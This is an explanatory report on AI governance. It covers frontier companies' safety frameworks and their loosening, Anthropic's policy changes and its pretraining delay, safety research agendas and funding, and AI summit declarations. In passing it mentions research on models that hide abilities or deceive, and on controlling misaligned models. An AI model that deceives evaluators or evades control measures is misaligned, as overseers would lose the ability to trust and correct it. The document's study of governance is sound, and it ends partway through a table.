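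The companies have also retreated from a much more demanding promise that was not on the White House list. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain dangers, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, so it has a much stronger reason to abandon this promise than to stop publishing a list of its model's capabilities.

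## Do company safety frameworks that cover few risks bind developers more tightly?

Covering few risks does not seem to make a company's safety framework more binding. Most frameworks name only two to four kinds of risk, yet nearly all let the company decide when a model has become dangerous, which safeguards are good enough and whether to stop. In the most detailed assessment so far, the best framework earned about a third of the available points. Several companies have also loosened their frameworks without lengthening their lists of risks.

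### How a framework works

Anthropic describes its framework as a set of "if-then" commitments. A typical framework has five steps:

1. The company names a risk, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, which is the ability that would make a model too dangerous to handle in the usual way.
3. It tests the model, ideally by trying as hard as a real attacker would to get dangerous help from it.
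4. If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights from theft, and others, such as filters, keep customers from misusing the model.
5. If the safeguards are missing or inadequate, the company stops developing or releasing the model until it has fixed them.

One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement shows that the second step can be precise enough for an outsider with the right data to check. A model reaches this threshold if it delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

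Most thresholds are looser. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of twelve companies 10% or less for numerical thresholds, because their frameworks used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful. Seven of the twelve also scored 10% or less for committing to a regular testing schedule, although Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

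### From Seoul to twelve documents

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, many companies promised to follow this approach. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes three promises about thresholds. Each company would define the point at which a risk becomes "intolerable", not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that point, and publish its thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company chose which risks to cover and set its own thresholds.

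Twelve signatories published frameworks, but six others, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had not done so by the time of Stelling and colleagues' assessment. Publishing was an easy target for Anthropic, which had released its first framework eight months before the summit. Anthropic credits that policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of a company announcement. The Seoul summit may therefore have steered the later adopters more than the leading developers.

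The Seoul list was short, but companies still acted more fully on the promise to publish a framework than on the much harder promise to halt development when safeguards fall short. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy of halting. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI promises to halt development at its critical threshold but doesn't address withdrawing a model that people already use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

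### What the twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally. A company scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Saying it "will" do something scored higher than saying it "may".

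Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall.

| Group of criteria | Highest company | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Setting and measuring acceptable risk | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
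| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

The gap between the median and the combined score is widest for governance, where companies could copy practices that banks and nuclear operators have used for years. The low combined score for setting and measuring acceptable risk may mean that nobody has worked out good methods for AI yet. The 54% may be optimistic because companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. These companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to keep them.

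Companies scored lowest on some of the practices that matter most when a list of risks is short. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already named, and the rest scored at most 10%. OpenAI did better in an early version of its framework, where it set up a dedicated workstream for finding new risks and acknowledged that its categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". The later version has no such commitment. Critics found the same weakness in the Millennium goals.

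No company scored above 22% on risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. If one company accepts a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance, their expected tolls are 100 deaths a year and 0.1 deaths a year. Both could still publish OpenAI's definition word for word. Unless a company states a probability, nobody outside it can show that it took too much risk.

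Independent oversight was also rare. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver gave a board committee clear responsibility for these risks. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Most frameworks leave the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to senior executives, who are also responsible for selling the model.

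### Do companies with fewer risks make firmer promises?

If a shorter list made a framework more binding, companies that name fewer risks should promise more about each one. The table compares three companies that group their risks under different numbers of headings. Google DeepMind's count is from before it merged two headings in April 2026.

| Company | Risk headings | Overall score | Reducing risks | Governance | Policy of stopping |
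|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 16% | 5% | 16% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 33% | 38% | 35% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 20% | 27% | 12% | 25% or less |

The last column only weakly fits the idea that narrower frameworks bind more tightly, because xAI earned its half marks for a heavily hedged promise to shut down a system. The other columns show no pattern. Three companies are also far too few for a firm conclusion, and xAI's two headings cover several different dangers. Cohere's narrow framework also fits the idea poorly. It explicitly leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI, saying research on these risks is immature, and it has the lowest overall score.

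Comparing risks within a single framework is more informative, because the length of the list is the same for all of them. xAI set a limit for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and attached no standard of acceptable risk to them. The best score among the twelve companies was 74% for securing models against theft, 40% for preventing misuse and 30% for keeping control of a misaligned model. Security teams can use established methods such as encryption, but researchers are still looking for reliable ways to control a misaligned model. How firmly a company commits to limiting a risk seems to depend more on whether it knows how to do so than on how many other risks its framework covers.

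Some thresholds also depend on what competitors do. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that can break into well-protected corporate networks on its own, a new Meta model with the same ability might not reach the threshold, because it would not uniquely enable the attack. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed similarly let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capability without them.

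Such clauses keep a careful company from falling behind less careful rivals, as the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out. But if every company measures itself against the others, any company that lowers its standard allows the rest to lower theirs. Even a framework with a single threshold could have this problem.

### What the scores miss

Stelling and colleagues rated what companies wrote, which can differ greatly from what the companies do. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July the company released its Grok 4 model, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released the model without the usual document describing them. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds and used "may" where the draft had used "would".

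Rankings also change when researchers consider evidence besides the frameworks. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the documents, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third on its framework, with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

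The 65 criteria are themselves a long list, with the same weakness as other long lists scored by the share of items completed. Each criterion is worth about 1.5 points out of 100 on average. Anthropic scored 50% for its policy of stopping, so deleting that policy would have lowered its total by around 0.8 points at the average weight. Raising its score for internal audit from 25% to 75% would have made up the loss. The scores therefore reflect how thorough a framework is better than how tightly it binds the company. A one-page document with a single strict limit and an outside inspector would score badly, although it might constrain a developer more than any of the twelve frameworks.

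### What companies changed, and why

Anthropic made the most important revision. According to GovAI, earlier versions specified the safeguards required at each capability level, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also added a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and rules for outside review.

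Anthropic gave three reasons, according to MarketNews: its capability thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, regulation was moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the requirements for the highest levels alone. Anthropic did not say it was trying to cover too many risks. Only the first reason concerns how the framework was written, and it is about the clarity of the thresholds.

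The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change, an Anthropic insider argues that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions explicitly allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On that view, Anthropic gave up a promise it might not have kept anyway and became more honest about its plans. But it had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, whatever its competitors did, and removing the promise to pause is hard to reconcile with that agreement.

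Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to redactions and to how the company reviews its reports. These revisions matter because a developer can change whether it meets a threshold by redefining the threshold.

Even a fixed threshold leaves room for judgment. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how Anthropic applied its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 9, the company wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of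 progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is going. Anthropic used the more cautious reading in the investor filing, but outsiders couldn't have known in advance which reading it would choose.

Google DeepMind's revision in 2025 gave it more freedom in several places at once. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions.

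| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as double the pace of 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration over "historical rates" |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Updating the argument that a model is safe | The company "will" update it | It "may" do so "if deemed necessary" |
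| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | A small added risk compared with competitors can justify deployment |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Some of the changes may be sensible, since a company can learn that its first threshold was badly chosen. Google DeepMind's internal practice also may not have changed. But without an explanation, readers can't distinguish learning from backsliding. The researchers contrast this with Anthropic, which dropped a bigger promise but defended the decision publicly and at length.

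OpenAI's revision in August 2026, after a model neared the critical threshold for cyber capability, is probably the clearest sign that a threshold can influence a developer, though the Hugging Face breach may also have contributed to the revision.

The revisions give little evidence that long lists weaken promises. xAI's framework had two headings when the company replaced "would" with "may", and Google DeepMind loosened thresholds for risks it already covered. Competition, unclear thresholds and what developers would lose by stopping explain these changes better, and all three would apply to a framework that covered a single risk.

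### One company's measures outside any agreed list

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to slow down because risk prevention was not keeping up with capabilities. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation and a set of measures that Anthropic had adopted on its own, though no agreed list required them.

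Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay, in which Amodei explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models as well, so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

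Another measure is a waiting period. Amodei recommends a law barring companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day period. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much time these measures would gain, and Lifland (2026) reports its median estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

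| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period, if kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |

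The six-week delay has a small effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates this effect, and all of these estimates are very uncertain. They still show that a promise can be precise and have little effect. Anthropic's waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, presumably because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors.

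These measures are easier to check than most of what the frameworks contain, because a training run has a start date but nobody can say exactly when uplift becomes "meaningful". But outsiders can't easily see what Anthropic would have done otherwise. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished training other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, who could help answer such questions if they are free to publish what they find.

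The roadmap that Anthropic added in February has some equally specific goals. One was to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. When Anthropic set the goal, it was moderately confident it would succeed, and it graded the result itself. Still, the goal had a deadline and a test, which most of the promises in the twelve frameworks lack.

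In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, but in November it delayed a training run alone. So a company can act without a standing promise, and it can also break a promise it has made. The promise would mainly have helped outsiders, who could have cited it if Anthropic had gone ahead with the run. Without it, the company chose when to start the delay and can decide when its security and alignment are good enough to end it. Amodei hopes to formalize the measures over time.

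Amodei also expects good practices to spread without an agreement. When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he believes this makes those companies more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but suspects that some candidates praise a practice only because they think it will help them get hired. He also objects that Anthropic's own standards are far too low, and that its racing to stay ahead pushes competitors to race too. If Anthropic's account is right, imitation helped the first frameworks spread. It could also spread weaker ones, since several companies now allow themselves to relax theirs when a competitor does.

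## Do agreed AI research agendas and summit declarations redirect effort and money?

Agreed agendas for AI safety research seem to have redirected little effort or money so far. Several large funds drew up their own priorities, and researchers seem to have changed topics mainly because the technology changed. The clearest exception is about $11 million in pledges connected to an agenda on AI-generated content. Summit declarations have shifted their focus from severe risks toward growth and access to AI, and more countries have signed them. There doesn't seem to be a before-and-after study of any of these agendas or declarations, so the evidence comes from what researchers published, what funders cited and what governments signed.

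### A research agenda without a ranking

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from China and the United States, and government officials, all in a personal capacity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which resulted from the meeting, covers technical research but not policy. It groups 13 numbered but unranked topics into three areas: assessing risks, developing systems that behave as intended, and controlling them after release.

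A committee of eight scientists based the first draft on the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 33 governments, and on more than a dozen other agendas and overviews. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each written one of those other documents. If the three companies now work on the agreed priorities, they may be continuing to follow priorities they already had.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed a second meeting, with participants from 13 countries. It added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. The 2025 edition had listed resilience as a topic within its control area, and both editions have 13 numbered topics, so the extra heading partly reflects reorganization. But the new edition also includes a guide to seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse and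 child safety, and has a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents.

The guide describes the most urgent research within each policy area but does not rank the areas. A funder who can afford only one project would still have to choose between, say, filtering weapons information out of training data and testing whether a model hides its abilities. On child safety, the guide says the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it, so more research money might not help much.

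### What it takes to rank the topics

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expert Survey* that the Singapore Consensus and similar overviews don't rank research directions. To produce a ranking for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, mostly rating only areas they knew.

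The experts rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score for each area.

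Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second (20.22), tests for deception and related abilities third (20.19), and monitoring AI agents fourth (19.70).

This order is fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, that area would have dropped to third. The researchers excluded 29 areas that had too few ratings, and two of the 15 areas they list as most promising miss their cutoff for tractability. They describe the results as directional, and the broad preference for practical tests over theory is probably more reliable than any single area's rank.

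The ranking also depends on the budget. Controlling who can access a model scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, because experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government with $1 billion might reasonably put it near the top. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list such areas separately for funders with more money or patience.

A survey can produce a ranking more easily than a conference because nobody has to agree to the result. In Singapore, a ranking would have required some participants to endorse a text that put their own field near the bottom.

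### What the companies publish

An earlier IAPS study shows how company research was divided before the Singapore meeting. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only papers on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents.

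| Topic | Company papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 (39%) |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internals) | 19 (24%) |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs of how a system will behave | 2 (3%) |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 (3%) |
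| Deliberately building small examples of misaligned models | 1 (1%) |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The companies' priorities differed from those of the experts surveyed a few months later. Two areas concerning interacting AI systems ranked seventh and eighth in the survey, and controlling untrusted models ranked fifteenth, but the companies had published no papers on either subject. Safety evaluations took three of the top five places in the survey and made up 11% of the companies' papers.

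Commercial value explains part of this pattern. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful, so companies have a strong reason to improve it. Preventing power-seeking can make a product less useful, because a system that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan and pursue goals persistently. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to remain uninterested in three neglected topics: interacting systems, safety by design and small examples of misalignment.

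Interpretability fits this explanation less well, because its commercial benefits are indirect yet it accounted for almost a quarter of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers. Companies may also keep some work secret, especially on robustness, because publishing a defense can help attackers get around it. A topic with no papers may also just be new or difficult.

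Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, cover more companies and a longer period. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They found that companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined.

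They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to risks in everyday use. About 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' matched. The table shows some of these subjects, with paper counts adjusted for shared authorship. We calculated the percentages as shares of each group's generative AI papers.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
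| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and related behavior | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |

Companies studied accuracy at twice the universities' rate, as we would expect if they prefer to study problems that make their products worse. They studied misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. But universities, which don't sell chatbots, rarely studied these subjects either. One reason may be that outsiders can't see companies' records of how people use their models, and publishing evidence of harm could expose the companies to lawsuits.

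Strauss and colleagues also blame an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a focus on unlikely but catastrophic risks from the models themselves. That focus could explain why companies study alignment instead of medical errors, but not why they published so little on interacting AI systems or control, which also concern severe risks. The small counts are approximate because a keyword search misses papers that use other terms.

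### Research topics changed before the agenda existed

Both studies end before the Singapore meeting, so they can serve only as baselines. AI safety research had already changed a great deal by then. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and other work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Robustness, defenses, limits on capabilities and the study of threats together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, a theoretical field, fell from 18% to under 1%. The paper links this shift to the spread of chatbots. An agenda written in 2025 can't have caused most of it, and may partly reflect a change that was already under way.

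Interpretability's share could have fallen while the number of papers on it grew, because the total number of safety papers rose. According to *Brainrot* (2026), leading AI conferences published about 600 papers on safety in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025.

The same study found that only 10 of roughly 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with AI's effects on cognition and mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills. The 2026 Singapore agenda made mental health and consumer protection one of its seven policy areas. If papers on mental health multiply while papers on similar unlisted topics do not, the agenda may have helped. But chatbots have played a part in several suicides, which would draw researchers to the subject anyway.

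### Money pledged in response to a list

The best example of money tied to an agreed agenda predates the Singapore Consensus. In November 2024, government AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union launched an international network and outlined a joint research agenda on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video). According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*, governments and foundations committed more than $11 million "in response to this agenda". The pledges reach that total if we count one year of Korean and Australian funding.

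| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US aid agency | $3.8 million | Safe AI in partner countries, including work on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship in line with the agenda |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting and preventing harm from synthetic content |
| Australia | $1.4 million a year | Identifying and reducing the risks |
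| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and foundations | $1 million | Safeguards in AI models and systems |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million | Support for the agenda |

Without the USAID money, which also covered wider work, the total is about $7.5 million. Some of that might have gone to synthetic content anyway, since fake images and fraud were already a public concern. At least one funder, the AI Safety Fund, followed up by asking for proposals on synthetic content and three other subjects. In December 2025 it awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects across its calls, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

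The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* lists 15 possible topics in four areas, from watermarks that survive translation to public trust in information. It doesn't rank them, and it acknowledges that there is "little consensus on what research areas to prioritize". The agenda was easy to support because it left funders free to choose among the topics. It could have moved money toward synthetic content as a whole, but it gave funders little reason to favor one topic over another.

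### Funds that wrote their own lists

Other programs have spent more without relying on an agreed list. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, planned to spend $40 million on 21 research areas under a call that closed in April 2025, the month of the first Singapore meeting. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, has since awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the fund's priorities as questions for particular disciplines. For more ideas, applicants can consult lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research, or they can propose something that isn't listed.

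In 2026 a group of funders offered $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. A priority list should help fill this sort of gap, since the three leading companies had published nothing on the topic and the surveyed experts rated it highly. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* credits three papers as its inspiration, each from an organization behind the fund: Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and the foundation itself. Google DeepMind's involvement also suggests that a company's interest in a neglected topic can grow quickly, perhaps because businesses now use many more agents.

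A list can influence a funder that never cites it. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute, ARIA and the foundation Schmidt Sciences contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, and all three organizations support the Alignment Project. The staff may have learned something in Singapore that changed their organizations' grants, or they may have brought existing priorities to the meeting. Citing a list is equally weak evidence of influence, because funders can describe existing work in the list's language, as development donors did with the development goals. Comparing each funder's grants on listed and unlisted topics, before and after an agenda, would show much more than the wording of its calls for proposals.

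### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Summit declarations are less specific than research agendas, but they show which AI issues governments will emphasize jointly. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The signatories included the United States and China, and the text acknowledged concerns about losing control of AI, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*.

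The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* finds some merit in the criticism that the new topics diluted the focus on safety. But AI companies also promised at the summit to publish safety frameworks, so adding two themes didn't prevent a fairly concrete result on severe risks.

The Paris summit in February 2025 moved further away from safety. The organizers replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name and kept safety as part of a "Trust" track. About 60 countries and organizations signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argues that the summit promoted AI instead of addressing the dangers of more advanced systems.

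In February 2026, 88 countries and international organizations adopted a nonbinding declaration in New Delhi (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The United States, China and Britain were among them, and three more countries joined soon afterward. The declaration has seven pillars, including wider access to AI, economic growth, science, and secure and trusted systems (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety* notes that the declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety", although it calls potential security aspects important.

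### Did the broader agenda help or hurt?

Critics argue that summits with many themes achieve little. Before the New Delhi summit, Transformer predicted that the meeting's lack of focus would make concrete results unlikely. In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco wanted the summits to concentrate on advanced AI and work closely with the safety institutes, because other international bodies already cover much of the rest.

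Others see the broader agenda as a way to include countries that had little say at Bletchley. Many governments worry less about losing control of an advanced model than about being unable to afford one. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* notes that France invited about 90 countries. It suggests that the wider scope could bring emerging AI powers such as India into the discussions, but acknowledges that the effects were uncertain. A more enthusiastic account on eTrade for all calls the Paris summit a success for turning toward inclusion and the public good.

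The number of signatories rose from 29 at Bletchley to 91 for the New Delhi declaration. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) reports that attendance grew from about 100 at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, though the last figure probably includes visitors to the accompanying expo. But the later signatories agreed to a different text. Their support helps with severe risks only if joining the process leads them to act on those risks, such as by testing models or funding safety research, and the signatures alone don't show that.

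The treatment of safety also seems to reflect a change in governments' priorities more than dilution by a longer list. A declaration with seven pillars is still short, and its drafters could have devoted one to severe risks but chose other subjects. A host that wants investment and access to computing power could make the same choice with only three pillars.

The retreat in the declarations also didn't stop safety work elsewhere. The number of conference papers on safety kept growing through 2025, and the second Singapore Consensus still covered loss of control. On February 20, 2026, as the New Delhi summit closed, Britain announced the Alignment Project's first grants and £5.6 million from OpenAI for the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The summit may have influenced the announcement's date, but Britain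 had launched the project the previous summer.

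## Which features of a list matter besides its length?

Ranking, precision, fit to the adopter, outside checking and penalties can each make it harder to get credit for the easy items on a list. Each also has a drawback, usually that fewer parties sign or that they agree to less. Checking may matter most, because a precise rule with a large fine does little if nobody notices when a company breaks it. California and the European Union have both attached fines to rules for AI developers, but neither seems to have fined a developer as of early December 2026.

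### Ranking 19 targets above the rest

Before governments adopted the 169 development targets, the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that compares policies by their costs and benefits, tried to persuade them to choose far fewer. More than a hundred researchers estimated the costs and benefits of over 100 possible targets. Three economists, two of them Nobel laureates, then reviewed the estimates and picked the 19 targets with the best value for money. Kydland, Schelling and Stokey estimate in *Smart Development Goals* that reaching those 19 would bring more than $15 of benefits for every dollar spent.

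Other accounts of the same project give different figures. Malay Mail's *More value for money in narrowing UN development goals for 2030* (2015) reports a return of $20 to $40 per dollar for the 19 targets and less than $10 for the full list. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Smart Development Targets* estimates that spending equally on all 169 targets would return about $7 per dollar, and reports that some of the targets do less good than they cost.

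One of the 19 targets is to speed up the growth of crop yields by 40%. The panel expected this to cost an extra $8 billion a year in agricultural research and to bring benefits worth $82 billion a year, partly because food would become cheaper. That returns $10.25 per dollar, so even a chosen target can fall well short of $15.

Most comparisons are harder because the benefits are not in dollars. Cutting tuberculosis deaths by 90% would also cost $8 billion, and would save up to 1.3 million lives a year. Comparing this with the research on crops requires putting a dollar value on a life. The two targets are equally good if that value is about $63,000 ($82 billion divided by 1.3 million). Tuberculosis comes first if a life is valued at $100,000, but the crops do if it is valued at $50,000. Better data can't settle which value is right, so governments that disagree about it may rank the targets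 differently.

Some benefits and costs are also hard to measure. Kydland and colleagues' summary gives no cost for six of the 19 targets. For example, it puts the damage from domestic violence at $4.4 trillion but doesn't estimate the cost of ending it. The panel may have had better figures than it published. Still, a ranking by return per dollar tends to favor subjects that economists already know how to measure, such as bed nets and vaccines.

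The comparison with the full list also assumes that governments spend equally on every target, which none does. Donors gave health about 150 times as much as oceans in the first six years of the longer list. The calculation shows how much good money could do, but not whether a shorter list would change how governments spend it.

A list of 19 targets would have left less room for cherry-picking than a list of 169. In the toy example where an adopter gets full credit for any three items, the three easiest would take a total effort of 0.30 on average with 19 items, compared with 0.035 with 169 and 0.67 with eight. The panel grouped its 19 targets by theme and didn't rank them against each other. Some of them are politically painful for governments, such as ending fossil fuel subsidies and lowering trade barriers, and governments could more easily overlook these on the longer list.

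The main drawback of ranking is that it leaves some subjects out. None of the 19 targets concerns drinking water or sanitation, although the researchers had studied both and the Millennium list included them. Countries and charities that cared about water had good reason to object, as did everyone else whose subject ranked low. In the end, governments kept all 169 targets.

### Rewriting a vague promise

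It is easier to make each item stronger than to agree on which items matter most. Wang and colleagues make three recommendations based on their study of the White House commitments:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- **Fit the adopter.** It should be written for a particular company, or for companies with a particular role, such as developing models or building products on top of them.
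- **Let the public check.** A company might, for example, have to report what it did about each commitment six months after signing.

The seventh White House commitment shows how much these changes could matter. In it, companies commit "generally" to several things, including "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. A company could claim to have done this by giving the team a bigger budget, a new name or a seat at a weekly meeting. The table gives one way to rewrite the promise, using details of our own, such as the 30 days.

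| Recommendation | Rewritten promise |
|---|---|
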